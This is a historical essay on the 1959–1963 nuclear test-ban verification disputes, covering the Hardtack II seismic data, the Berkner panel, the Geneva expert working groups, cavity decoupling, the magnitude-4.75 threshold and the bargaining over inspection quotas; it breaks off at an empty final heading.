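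Eisenhower was furious when he heard about the data, according to one account that Jacobson and Stein cite, but he insisted on telling both the Soviet government and the American public. Some officials feared that the United States would appear to be going back on the 1958 report. Eisenhower dismissed this concern, and eventually came to see the disclosure as a good test of Soviet intentions because Soviet scientists could check the data themselves. Another argument for disclosure was that opponents of a test ban knew about the results and could have leaked them at a worse moment.

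### The disclosure and the Soviet refusal

Wadsworth told Semen Tsarapkin, now the chief Soviet negotiator, about the new data on 5 January as planned. The president's science advisers released their statement the same day instead of on Tuesday, and it included the estimate of a tenfold increase. The Soviet government therefore had almost no time to consider the data before the advisers published a conclusion about it.

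The American delegation also had no proposal for repairing the system. Several State Department officials had doubted that the agencies in Washington could agree on a reasonable one. Without a proposal, opponents of a ban could cite the data as proof that underground tests were impossible to police, and the Soviet side could treat the data as an excuse for more inspectors.

Two days later Wadsworth formally proposed the joint working group, and Tsarapkin refused. He argued that new information would always turn up and that negotiations needed a fixed basis, which the experts' report provided. He said the organisation that would run the control system could deal with new data later, and that scientific progress would make explosions easier to detect. He also accused the West of using the data to justify ten times as many inspections as the experts had contemplated.

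Under the Western draft, every additional unidentified event above 5 kt meant another on-site inspection, and many would be on Soviet territory. This gave Soviet officials an obvious reason not to discuss the data at all, although Keeny had expected it to make them more cooperative.

Tsarapkin's procedural argument had some merit. Fisk had said privately that further tests could change the estimates again, and if every revision reopened the talks, they might never finish. The Western reply was also reasonable. Wadsworth and Ormsby-Gore said they could not have defended a treaty before Congress or Parliament if they had suppressed the information and it had later come out. The experts' report had no procedure for revisions, so neither side had a rule to appeal to.

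In March the Soviet Union agreed to an American treaty article requiring a review of the control system two years after the treaty took effect. Both governments therefore accepted that the technical findings might have to change, but they disagreed about whether to change them before or after signing. This resembled their old disagreement over whether controls or a ban should come first.

Two Soviet scientists who had advised the Eastern delegation in 1958, Y. V. Riznichenko and L. Brekhovski, gave a substantive reply in Pravda on 20 January. Their best point was that the change in Rainier's magnitude fell within experimental accuracy. They also noted correctly that the instruments that recorded Logan and Blanca did not meet the experts' specifications, although no permanent station yet had instruments that did.

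Some of the Soviet scientists' other objections were harder to settle. They complained that the new estimate relied too much on seven temporary stations, which they considered less effective than permanent ones. Romney told the Senate subcommittee that the temporary stations had better equipment and on average gave better results, but Hans Bethe told it a few days later that they were generally not as good. The Soviet scientists also wanted the Americans to include records from other stations in the United States and abroad. American scientists later added these, but for almost a year Soviet authorities turned down their requests for Soviet records.

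One objection was wrong. Riznichenko and Brekhovski dismissed Blanca because they believed the explosion had burst out of the ground and lost some of its energy, but the cavity had caved in several seconds after the seismic waves had left. Specialists from both sides could probably have settled this in an afternoon with the records, but Tsarapkin had refused to let them meet.

The data had also changed the debate in the United States. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Senator Humphrey told the Senate on 20 January that the results were genuine but did not show that a detection system was infeasible. Wadsworth was losing hope. In mid-February, he told Herter in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Conference on the Discontinuance of Nuclear Tests* that the experts' system "had been overrated, or is at least suspect", and advised a recess. He feared that the Senate might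 reject a treaty even if the Soviet Union signed it, and he thought a rejection would be far worse for the United States than failing to agree.

### The Berkner panel's repairs

Killian had meanwhile asked a new panel whether existing technology could improve the Geneva system without adding staffed control posts. Lloyd Berkner, head of the research organisation Associated Universities, chaired the panel, and eight of its members were geophysicists. The Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) met on 6 and 7 January, immediately after the disclosure, and identified four promising methods.

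The simplest improvement was to put about 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten. Ground noise differs somewhat from spot to spot, so averaging the readings from many instruments reduces the noise relative to a real signal. If the noise at each instrument were independent, ten times as many instruments would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Killian's committee had suggested a factor of three in December, but the Berkner panel expected only 1.5 to 2.5. By the rough calculation above, the new data had raised the signal needed by a factor of 2.5, so larger arrays would offset that increase only if they performed at the top of the panel's range.

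Another method used slow waves that travel along the earth's surface, which earthquakes and explosions produce in different patterns. The panel conservatively estimated that this method would identify a quarter of events of 5 kt and above as earthquakes. The panel also hoped to place seismometers in holes several thousand feet deep, away from surface noise. This might make small signals ten times easier to detect, if engineers could get the instruments to work at that depth.

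The most ambitious proposal was to fill the gaps between control posts in earthquake zones with unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart. Since the posts were about 1,000 kilometres apart, each would need around 35 automatic stations. A 1 kt explosion like those in Nevada would then give a readable first motion at nine stations on average. According to Richards and Zavales, the panel expected in its later findings that such a network would identify 98 per cent of 1 kt events. The equipment might cost only $10,000 to $30,000 per station, but technicians would have to visit each one every month or two, often in remote country. The panel also accepted that a host government might sometimes tamper with the results. The plan technically met Killian's request because it added no staffed posts, but it would have put far more foreign equipment on Soviet soil than the experts had agreed to.

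The panel gave Eisenhower its main findings on 16 March, including these estimates of how many continental earthquakes worldwide the network would fail to identify each year:

| Basis of estimate | 5 kt and above | 10 kt and above | 20 kt and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, August 1958 | 20–100 | – | – |
| Geneva system, with Hardtack II data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Same system, with improvements then available | 300 | 40 | 15 |

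With the new data, the experts' range of 20 to 100 ambiguous events fits only explosions of 20 kt and above. The panel expected larger arrays and additional ways of identifying earthquakes to lower that threshold to 10 kt, restoring only part of the lost capability. At 5 kt there would still be at least three times as many ambiguous events as the experts had predicted.

All of these estimates still depended on Rainier and Hardtack II, as the panel pointed out. In early February, McCone used this point in *Letter From McCone to John Foster Dulles* to argue that the United States should not yet agree to stop underground tests. He noted that every test so far had been in Nevada tuff and that many of the proposed improvements were still theoretical. His Commission had opposed a test ban before any of this data existed, but his point about the tuff was sound, because nobody knew whether explosions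 in other rock would produce stronger or weaker signals.

The panel responded by proposing to spend more than $52 million on seismology research over two years. The United States had been spending about $0.7 million a year on the whole field. The government adopted much of the programme, which became known as VELA Uniform and, according to the National Academies, set up a standard network of seismograph stations.

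However, money could not immediately provide the test explosions the panel most needed. The State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* lists the panel's recommendations alongside those of a panel on high-altitude tests, including an immediate series of test explosions in different environments. Many could use conventional explosives, but a complete evaluation would probably require nuclear ones, and the United States had stopped nuclear testing when the treaty talks began.

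The findings were also slow to circulate. When Wadsworth testified to the Senate subcommittee on 25 March, neither he nor the senators had seen them. The American delegation submitted them to the Geneva conference on 12 June, more than five months after it told Tsarapkin that the experts' figures were wrong.

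## Why the experts could not agree a second time

For ten months the Soviet delegation refused to discuss the Hardtack II data. On 3 November 1959 Tsarapkin partly gave way. He proposed a new group of experts to decide which seismic events should qualify for an on-site inspection, and he said they could look at the new data for that purpose. Jacobson and Stein report that diplomats then argued for three weeks over the group's terms of reference. The agreed terms did not mention the new data, but they required the experts to consider all relevant data and studies as well as starting from the conclusions of 1958.

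Technical Working Group 2 met in Geneva from 25 November to 18 December. Fisk, Fedorov and Penney led the American, Soviet and British teams, as they had in 1958.

### Two sets of instructions

Barth, who worked from the verbatim records, found that senior officials in Washington wrote the American instructions only days before the meeting. They asked the scientists to update the 1958 estimates of what the network could detect and to suggest improvements. They also wanted criteria for telling explosions from earthquakes and for ordering inspections. Fedorov came to protect the 1958 report because it was the technical basis for a ban on all tests. He treated its conclusions as scientific facts and the American reading of the new data as mere "views". Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet scientists' behaviour that these scientists could not accept any finding that made the network look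 worse or implied more control posts or inspections. The two teams therefore disagreed from the start about whether the Americans' main task was on the agenda.

Both sides of Washington's debate over a test ban had wanted the meeting. Opponents of a comprehensive ban expected the scientists to disagree, which would justify a more limited treaty, while supporters hoped they would find a solution or at least keep the negotiations going. The day before the group met, Herter said it would be difficult to accept a comprehensive ban if American scientists judged the instruments inadequate. Soviet delegates could reasonably suspect that the American team had come to prove the instruments inadequate.

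The American scientists also had a reason to be cautious. Diplomats had provisionally agreed that any major change to the network would need the consent of all three nuclear powers, so an optimistic mistake might be impossible to correct later. Fisk said that his team had been "as careful and as conservative as we could".

### The seismograph

The Americans had recorded Logan and Blanca mainly with the Benioff seismograph, a standard instrument for the rapid vibrations that arrive first from a distant event. Ivan Pasechnik, the Soviet instrument specialist, argued that it distorted signals and repeated the January Pravda article's complaint that it did not match the 1958 specification. Fisk replied that no Soviet seismograph matched the specification either. When the Americans tried to interpret the specification, Fedorov said sarcastically that people had interpreted the Bible in many ways,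 but the 1958 report was too clear for that.

In the second week, the scientists discovered that the Russian and English texts of the report differed. Each side had read its own version as recommending instruments like those it already used. The only American at the 1958 conference who spoke fluent Russian had left before the delegates prepared the final texts.

The Americans then built a seismograph to the Soviet reading of the specification and installed it in Oklahoma on 9 December, beside an instrument like those used for Hardtack II. When a small earthquake occurred within eight hours, the new seismograph showed the direction of first motion much less clearly than the instrument beside it. One earthquake is a small sample, but the comparison directly addressed the Soviet complaint by suggesting that the Geneva instrument would have made Logan and Blanca harder to identify. The Soviet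 scientists still maintained that the Hardtack II recordings were irrelevant because the instruments did not match the specification, which by then was an argument about the wording of the report.

### Which readings to average

Magnitude readings for the same explosion varied widely from station to station. The American scientists averaged all the readings for the Blanca explosion and got 4.8. Yurii Riznichenko, one of the two Soviet scientists who had written in Pravda in January, left some out and got 5.1.

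Riznichenko excluded every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion. Seismic waves are unusually weak over much of this range, because a layer hundreds of kilometres down slows them and spreads them out. Richards and Zavales put this "shadow zone" at about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, and note that including stations there tended to lower the magnitudes calculated for Logan and Blanca. Riznichenko said the exclusion would last only until someone had analysed how far the zone distorted the readings. Romney replied that it had no seismological justification, which seems too strong, since the shadow zone gave Riznichenko a physical reason to leave those stations out.

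Riznichenko also wanted to drop two stations in southern California, Woody and Barrett, whose readings were far below those of the others. Dropping them was harder to defend, because it raised the average in much the same way as the American analysts' earlier mistake over Rainier. John Tukey, the statistician on the American team, said other statisticians would look at anyone who used the Soviet method "in a very peculiar way".

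### Two formulas for the same explosions

The choice of readings affected the formula each side used to convert an explosion's yield into a seismic magnitude. With M for magnitude, Y for yield in kilotons and logarithms to base 10, the formulas were:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The table compares them with two formulas that seismologists published decades later, one for the Nevada test site and one for part of the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Richards and Zavales cite both formulas.

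| Yield | American, 1959 | Soviet, 1959 | Gap | Nevada, 1981 | Kazakhstan, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kt | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 5 kt | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kt | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

The 1959 formulas nearly agree at 20 kt but differ by 0.55 magnitude units at 1 kt. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become ten times more common with each unit decrease in magnitude, so a gap of 0.55 changes the count by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. The American scientists estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as large as a 1 kt explosion. Dividing by 3.5 gives about 7,000, close to the Soviet estimate of 7,400, so the choice of formula explains nearly all of the difference. The Soviet scientists later lowered their estimate to 3,000, a further drop that the formulas do not explain. The 1958 experts had estimated 10,000, so each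 side was now using the same new data to move the number in the direction that suited its government.

A rough reconstruction shows where the gap came from. The line M = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y closely fits the magnitudes the Americans had calculated in January for Rainier, Logan and Blanca. According to Richards and Zavales, Romney had apparently been using this formula. The steeper American line of late 1959 also took in much smaller explosions, which the Soviet scientists left out. Leaving them out accounts for about 0.25 magnitude units of the gap at 1 kt. The other 0.3 matches the difference between the Soviet average for Blanca and the lower American one. The later Nevada formula gives a magnitude of 3.92 at 1 kt, which suggests that the Soviet scientists were right to distrust the smallest explosions but wrong to raise the readings for the larger ones.

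They also disagreed about the magnitude scale. Charles Richter had defined magnitude only for local earthquakes in California. Seismologists had since extended it to distant events, which left three scales that did not quite match and no exact way to convert between them. Riznichenko hinted that the Americans had chosen the local scale because it gave low readings. Romney called Riznichenko's presentation "an incredibly complicated distortion". Both sides cited Richter and his colleague Beno Gutenberg as authorities, and Fedorov complained that the argument was turning into horse-trading.

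The number of earthquakes was even less certain than the formulas. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist on the American team, told Congress in April 1960 that good records of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. Estimates for the Soviet Union had errors larger than the whole change due to Hardtack II, and he thought Americans had probably overemphasised the issue. Many of his American colleagues had come to share the Soviet view that the number of inspections was essentially a political question.

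Later evidence lowered the estimates. Romney had estimated about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year, but Richards and Zavales give a modern figure of about 7,500. Combined with the later formulas, this figure implies roughly 9,000 earthquakes a year as large as a 1 kt explosion in Nevada, and about 2,700 as large as one in Kazakhstan. The lowest Soviet estimate was therefore about right for the main Soviet test site. The match was largely luck, because every explosion the scientists had discussed took place in Nevada.

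An early hint that Soviet rock might give stronger signals came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia. They reported a signal as strong as a 5 kt explosion would give under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter, a RAND physicist who had been on the American team, refused to accept this because the engineers had given no details to confirm it. Richards and Zavales think the claim was about right.

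### Which events to inspect

The group's official task was to write criteria for inspections. The American scientists saw no point in discussing these until both sides agreed on the data, but the Soviet team presented a draft on 3 December. Its criteria would have classified an event as an earthquake if it was centred in a densely populated area or was too deep for anyone to have drilled there. The Americans objected that the population rule was political. They also calculated that the Soviet criteria would have classified the nuclear tests Logan and Blanca as earthquakes.

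The depth rule made sense only if seismologists could measure depth reliably. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device called Gnome in salt about 350 metres below ground in New Mexico. Seismic readings placed it at a depth of about 130 kilometres, which would have exempted it from inspection.

The American draft of 11 December took the opposite approach and left most recorded events open to inspection. Fedorov said that this reversed the principle of selection. The Americans agreed with his description of the result but said that existing knowledge did not allow them to rule out more events. Brown wrote in *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone* that the draft was as optimistic as the delegation felt it could be without classifying most small underground explosions as earthquakes.

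The disagreement was partly about which mistake to avoid. Strict criteria for treating an event as suspicious would spare the host country needless inspections but might clear a secret test, while loose criteria would catch more secret tests but lead to more needless inspections. Better seismology could reduce both errors, but it could not determine how many needless inspections were worth accepting to avoid missing one explosion. Fedorov said that scientists ought to help their political officers identify suspicious events. Fisk replied that "science is not the servant of political expediency". Neither government had told its scientists how to make the trade-off, at least not in a form they could share.

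The American team also had evidence that inspections might not work well. Field studies during Hardtack II suggested that inspectors would have only a small chance of finding radioactive debris from a secret explosion. Fisk mentioned the problem in a full session, and the delegation put the studies into the record but chose not to stress them because it considered the new seismic data and decoupling more important.

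### Decoupling

Decoupling means weakening an explosion's seismic signal by setting it off in a large underground cavity. An explosion packed tightly in rock crushes the surrounding rock and pushes it permanently outward, which produces strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls, so it presses on them less. If the pressure is low enough, the rock remains elastic, so the walls move out slightly and spring back, and much less of the energy turns into seismic waves.

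The idea of muffling an explosion in a large cavity came from a search for ways to cheat. After the 1958 conference, Teller asked scientists at Livermore and RAND how a clever violator might avoid detection. They suggested a porous container like an eggshell and another that would expand like a lung, but none of the ideas seemed practical until Latter looked again at large cavities. He found that Bethe's 1958 argument against muffling did not apply if the cavity was big enough for the rock to stay elastic. When Latter presented this to the president's science advisers in January 1959, Bethe and the others accepted it in general terms.

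Latter estimated that a cavity could reduce the signal by a factor of 300, or about 2.5 units of magnitude, whereas the revision of Rainier's magnitude had been only 0.19. A 10 kt explosion would fall from magnitude 4.65 to below 2.2 by the American formula, far below what the Geneva system could reliably detect. Most of the American scientists at the meeting considered this much more damaging than the Hardtack II data and saw no effective remedy.

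The cavity would be hard to dig. To hide 10 kt, a violator would need a spherical hole 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground. The hole's volume has to grow with the yield, so 1 kt would need a hole about 170 feet across, and 300 kt would need one more than 1,100 feet across. Barth notes that a factor of 300 could in theory conceal an explosion twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but this required a hole that no one knew how to dig in secret.

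The Berkner panel heard Latter's estimate in early 1959, and Bethe suggested that the reduction might even be by a factor of 700. In its published findings, the panel mentioned only a reduction of "ten or more". Richards and Zavales treat this as the panel's own, less pessimistic estimate. Jacobson and Stein call it a grossly misleading understatement, but suggest the panel may have been cautious because nobody had tested the theory. The figure was defensible as a minimum, but it gave the Soviet government and the public little idea of what worried American scientists.

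Secrecy made this worse. The government did not declassify Latter's paper until October 1959, partly because it would show the Soviet Union how to evade the control system. Until then, officials and scientists who worried mainly about decoupling had to argue in public about Hardtack II instead, and supporters of a ban could not answer the decoupling objection because they had not heard it.

Bethe and Latter presented the theory to the working group in its second week. Bethe later wrote that he was "deeply embarrassed", because it implied that the Soviet Union might cheat on a massive scale. He thought the Soviet scientists looked stunned. Fedorov first questioned whether the subject was on the agenda. He later asked whether Latter, who had written a book with Teller opposing a test ban, had come to help end testing or to prevent that. One Soviet scientist argued that a cavity would have almost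 no effect on the signal, and another argued that a cavity might even strengthen it.

Accounts differ on how this argument ended. Barth writes that the Soviet side rejected the theory as speculation. Jacobson and Stein report that after formal and informal meetings the Soviet scientists accepted the calculations but said there was no proof that decoupling would work in practice. Richards and Zavales give the same account. The Soviet scientists could have held both views, since no one had seen a nuclear explosion in a cavity. British scientists had set off small TNT charges in cavities, and the results tended to support Latter.

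Later experiments confirmed the principle of decoupling but not the factor of 300. Project Cowboy, an American series of chemical explosions in cavities, began on 17 December 1959, the day before the group broke up, and gave a reduction below 300. The first nuclear test of the theory came in 1966, when the United States set off Sterling, a 380-ton explosion, in a Mississippi salt dome. Its cavity had been left by Salmon, a 5.3 kt explosion packed in the salt in 1964. Sterling's signal was about 70 times weaker than a packed explosion of the same size would have produced. Decoupling was therefore a real problem, and a larger one than the Berkner panel's figure suggested. But Sterling's cavity came from an explosion fourteen times as powerful, which a violator could hardly have kept secret. Engineers could also dissolve a cavity out of salt with water, but that was slow and expensive. In 1962,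 American planners expected a cavity for a 100-ton test to take a year and cost $3.2 million.

### Two other expert meetings

Technical Working Group 1, which met from 22 June to 10 July 1959, had reached an agreement on how to detect nuclear explosions at high altitudes and in space. The 1958 experts had recommended no equipment for this. Fedorov led the Soviet team and Panofsky the American one. The group considered ten methods and recommended nine. Time magazine reported that one proposal was to put five or six satellites in orbit 18,000 miles from the earth.

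The American scientists were no better prepared than in 1958. Officials tracked down Panofsky while he was driving across the country with his family, and the secretary of state briefed him for fifteen minutes. Nobody told him how large an explosion the United States could accept missing or how much it would spend on detection. But this time the scientists listed alternatives in some areas and left governments to choose between them. They also avoided saying how to identify a violator and when to inspect.

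The group's one clear failure concerned a type of radar that can detect disturbances in the upper atmosphere. Fedorov refused to recommend it, eventually saying that it had uses unrelated to test detection, by which he meant observing missile launches. The scientists recorded their disagreement, but their report did not mention the gap in coverage it left.

So the same Soviet chairman, under the same government, could agree on difficult technical questions. In 1959 the group had little earlier work to defend, and the satellites it recommended would not have put foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. The talks ran into trouble where a method threatened Soviet secrecy. The Soviet Union accepted the group's recommendations in August, but the United States did not offer treaty language until April 1961, because its agencies could not agree on the risk and few officials wanted to pay for the full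 system.

The Surprise Attack Conference, which opened in Geneva on 10 November 1958, failed at a much earlier stage. Experts from East and West were supposed to study how to reduce the danger of a sudden attack, but they never agreed on an agenda. William Foster, the chief American delegate, tried to restrict the talks to technical matters. His Soviet counterpart, Vasily Kuznetsov, also wanted to discuss foreign bases and cuts in conventional forces. Eastern broadcasts that the CIA (1958) collected criticized Foster for speaking of "reducing" the danger instead of "preventing" it. N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva* reports that when the talks adjourned on 18 December, Kuznetsov accused the West of using them to gather military information.

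Eisenhower's science advisers had warned in July 1958, before the talks began, that nobody could study surprise attack in a limited technical way, according to a record in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. A State Department record notes that Foster later insisted the talks had not been futile, since they had provided some useful intelligence on Soviet military thinking, which would not have reassured Kuznetsov. The test-ban experts had begun with a similar dispute, but unlike the experts on surprise attack, they also had the specific question of what instruments could detect.

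### Bad faith or real uncertainty

Technical Working Group 2 ended with a short procedural report and four annexes. One annex listed agreed improvements to instruments and techniques, and the other three gave the separate views of the American, Soviet and British teams. At the diplomatic conference the next day, Fedorov attacked the Americans' scientific integrity. Ten days later Eisenhower blamed "politically guided Soviet experts" for the failure.

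The political scientist Robert Gilpin reached a similar verdict in 1962, writing that the Soviet scientists had used "specious scientific arguments" against the new data and had turned to contrived technicalities when those arguments failed. Barth disagrees. He finds no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and thinks the data were uncertain enough for each team to interpret them in its government's favour.

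If Gilpin is right, the Soviet arguments should look weak on their merits, and the Soviet scientists should have kept making them after they were refuted. The seismograph dispute fits this well, because the Soviet team kept its objection after the Oklahoma comparison had greatly weakened it. The inspection criteria fit too, because the Soviet scientists had proposed rules that would have exempted two known nuclear explosions from inspection, and they left these rules out of their final report.

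The dispute over magnitudes fits Barth's account better. The shadow zone was real, the scales were inconsistent, and later research supported parts of both positions. The British team sided with the Americans on most points but not on magnitude or the number of earthquakes, which is good evidence that an informed scientist could doubt the American figures without taking orders from Moscow. Soviet scientists had also raised serious objections before. During the 1958 conference, Scoville described the seismic dispute in *Extract of a Letter From Dr. Scoville to Mr. Andry* as "a real scientific difference of opinion" and noted that the Soviet side had brought data from chemical explosions.

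But uncertainty alone does not explain why nearly every disputed Soviet choice made monitoring look easier. Scientists free to follow their own judgement would probably have disagreed among themselves sometimes, or conceded more points that hurt their government's case. Bethe, for example, supported a test ban but still presented decoupling, which weakened the case for one. Uncertainty allowed competent scientists to defend opposing conclusions, and the Soviet instructions largely determined which ones their team defended. American caution had a similar effect, though the American scientists had more freedom. Gilpin partly recognised this symmetry when he wrote that the Soviet scientists were "actually no more political" than the Americans.

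The format of the meeting probably made it harder for anyone to concede. The Americans had asked from early on for small informal sessions where seismologists could go through the records together, but the Soviet team did not agree until the final week. Jacobson and Stein write that these sessions removed some differences and narrowed others. Brown, however, told McCone that the gap had not narrowed on any technical item of substance, which fairly describes the final annexes. Fisk suggested meeting again in January, but the scientists concluded that further sessions would not resolve their differences.

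## How technical uncertainty became a dispute over thresholds and inspections

After Technical Working Group 2 broke up in December 1959, the American government sought a treaty that did not depend on an agreed technical finding about small underground explosions. On 11 February 1960 Wadsworth proposed an immediate ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water, and in space up to a height still to be settled. The ban would cover underground explosions only if they produced a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more. Smaller ones would remain legal until joint research made them easier to monitor.

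### The 4.75 threshold

American officials thought an explosion of 19 or 20 kt in Nevada would produce a magnitude of 4.75. They believed the Geneva system could not reliably identify anything much smaller. At congressional hearings that April, even Bethe and Teller put its limit at about 19 kt.

The proposal also dropped the demand to inspect every unidentified event above 5 kt. Inspectors would visit 30 per cent of unidentified events above the threshold, or 20 per cent of all located events if the two sides could not agree on criteria. Officials expected either formula to produce about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union.

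Tsarapkin objected that small tests would continue and that scientists disagreed about how to measure magnitude. But on 19 March the Soviet government accepted the threshold, provided that all three powers also stopped smaller tests during a joint research programme, which Tsarapkin suggested could last four or five years. The number of inspections would be a political compromise, and inspectors could use them on events of any size.

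Officials in Washington were divided over the offer. McCone opposed it, and Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, called it a "pig in the poke". James Douglas, the deputy secretary of defense, argued that stationing inspectors inside the Soviet Union would be worth more than anything the United States could learn from further tests. Eisenhower sided with Douglas. On 29 March he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a voluntary halt to smaller tests once the powers had signed a treaty. Jacobson and Stein judge that by mid-May the two sides had a mutually acceptable framework. They still disagreed about the number of inspections, the length of the halt, and what would happen if the research failed.

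Scientists from the three countries met in Geneva on 11 May to plan the research. Mikhail Sadovsky, who led the Soviet team, refused to test decoupling but was otherwise unusually frank. He said his side would be "completely satisfied" if it could soon detect and identify 5 kt explosions, a problem the 1958 report had treated as largely solved. Five days later a summit meeting in Paris collapsed over the American U-2 spy plane that the Soviet Union had shot down. On 27 May Tsarapkin announced that his government had no doubts about the 1958 report and therefore saw no need for research on its own territory.

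### What a magnitude limit would have limited

The threshold was a limit on the signal, whereas governments cared about the size of the explosion. Converting one into the other requires a formula. The American officials apparently used M = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, where M is magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons. Setting M to 4.75 gives log Y = 1.275, or about 19 kt. Other formulas give very different answers:

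| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| American officials, 1960: M = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | 18.8 kt |
| American team in Geneva, December 1959: M = 3.65 + log Y | 12.6 kt |
| Soviet team in Geneva, December 1959: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y | 6.7 kt |
| Nevada, published 1981: M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 10.6 kt |
| Main Soviet site, published 1992: M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 2.5 kt |

The two 1959 rows are approximate because seismologists used magnitude scales that did not quite match. The last two rows show a more serious problem, which is that the same limit would have been much stricter for the Soviet Union than for the United States. Richards and Zavales point out that it would have held tests at the main Soviet site, in East Kazakhstan, to about a quarter of the yield it allowed in Nevada.

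The Soviet Union may have suspected this. It accepted the threshold sixteen days after its own large chemical explosion in Kirgizia had given a surprisingly strong signal. American scientists were similarly surprised in December 1961 by Gnome, the 3 kt test in salt. They had expected salt to give a signal about two and a half times weaker than tuff, but Gnome's signal was stronger than that of Logan, a 5 kt explosion in tuff.

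Loose ground had the opposite effect. American scientists found that an explosion in alluvium, a loosely packed sediment, produced a signal only about a seventh as strong as one in tuff. In 1962 a Defense Department panel under Paul Nitze estimated that a proposed network could detect explosions of 1.5 to 3 kt in tuff but only 10 to 20 kt in alluvium. With a sevenfold difference in signal, a magnitude limit that restricted tests in tuff to 10 kt would let a country test nearly 70 kt in alluvium. The ground would probably cave in and leave a visible hole, but the test would still be within the limit.

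Measurement error would have made the threshold even less precise. With the usual margin of plus or minus 0.4, an explosion measured at magnitude 4.75 in Nevada could have had a yield from about 3 to 33 kt by the later formula. The United States dropped the threshold in 1962, partly because magnitude was so hard to determine.

Writing the treaty in terms of magnitude made sense because instruments record magnitude. A limit in kilotons would have matched the military concern better, but each side would have needed to know the rock at the other's test sites before it could check compliance. The treaty could have allowed for this with test explosions of known yield at each site and a rule for revising the conversion from magnitude to yield. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a similar weakness in a limit on training compute, which a developer with more efficient algorithms could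 obey while still producing the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent.

### From twenty inspections to seven

The number of inspections depended heavily on the number of control posts. Richard Latter, the RAND physicist who had helped calculate the 650-post network in 1958, showed this to Congress in April 1960. He assumed the 4.75 threshold and that 30 per cent of unidentified events would be inspected. With 21 posts in the Soviet Union, and others only in the United States and Britain, about 53 Soviet earthquakes a year would remain unidentified, leading to 16 inspections. Adding four posts in the Soviet Union would reduce these figures to 20 and 6. American negotiators were asking for about twenty inspections at the time.

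The Soviet Union proposed its own quota of three inspections a year in July 1960. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, three months after resuming tests, and said that each country's own instruments could monitor a ban.

| Date | Western demand for yearly inspections in the Soviet Union | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | about 20 | no figure |
| July 1960 | about 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | none |
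| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |

Part of the fall in the Western figure came from better data. In March 1962 British and American experts agreed that Western instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect about 125 shallow Soviet events a year, down to magnitude 4.75 or slightly less. By July, Project Vela, the American research programme that followed the Berkner panel's advice, had shown that there were far fewer earthquakes than previously estimated. The old estimates for the Soviet Union were extrapolated from records for 1932 and 1936. More recent records lowered the estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and for those above 4.0 from 600 to 170. American officials now expected only 10 to 15 unidentified Soviet events a year above 4.75.

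Scientists also suggested a way to reduce the need for inspections. In September 1962, at a Pugwash conference, where scientists from East and West met privately, three Americans and three Soviets proposed sealed automatic seismic stations. The Soviet signatories included Riznichenko, who had disputed the American magnitudes in 1959. The six wrote that with these "black boxes", a control commission would need to request very few inspections. In December the Soviet Union offered three sites and agreed to let foreigners help deliver and replace the equipment. It first presented the boxes as a substitute for inspections, but on 19 December Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he would also accept two or three inspections a year.

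Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer. He wrote that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had told the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean said the only figure he had mentioned was eight to ten. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had also privately urged Fedorov to return to a small number of inspections so that talks could restart. Soviet delegates later claimed that Wiesner had named two or three. American delegates firmly denied the Soviet account of Dean's conversation but never denied the account of Wiesner's, and some American officials conceded that there might have been an honest misunderstanding. Khrushchev later told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had relied on these assurances to persuade his Council of Ministers to accept three inspections, and that he felt betrayed when the West asked for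 more. Personal contacts between scientists had helped restart the negotiations, but they had also allowed an informal remark to be mistaken for a government's position.

In the talks that followed, the United States reduced its request for automatic stations on Soviet territory from ten to seven, while the Soviet Union would accept only three. In February 1963 the United States also lowered its demand for inspections to seven, but the Soviet limit was again three. Neither figure meant much without rules for the visits. The Americans wanted to agree on the area inspectors could search, who would choose the sites and who would be on the team, but the Soviet side wanted to settle the number first.

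As a rough calculation, if a secret test above magnitude 4.75 were one of twelve unidentified events in a year and inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would reach the right site 25 per cent of the time and seven would reach it 58 per cent. If inspectors at the right site found proof only half the time, the chances of finding proof would be about 13 and 29 per cent. Intelligence reports would help inspectors choose better than at random. But after the 1960 hearings several members of Congress thought an inspection had almost no chance of finding proof, and if they were right, seven inspections would hardly be better than three.

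William Foster, who now headed the American disarmament agency, had a better argument for the higher number. A country would have to save one or two inspections for the end of the year to keep deterring cheating, so a quota of three would leave it only one or two to use before then. This is a good argument for more than three inspections, but it does not show that the quota should be seven. Wiesner thought five would be enough, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was reportedly willing to accept six.

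### Who decides what is adequate

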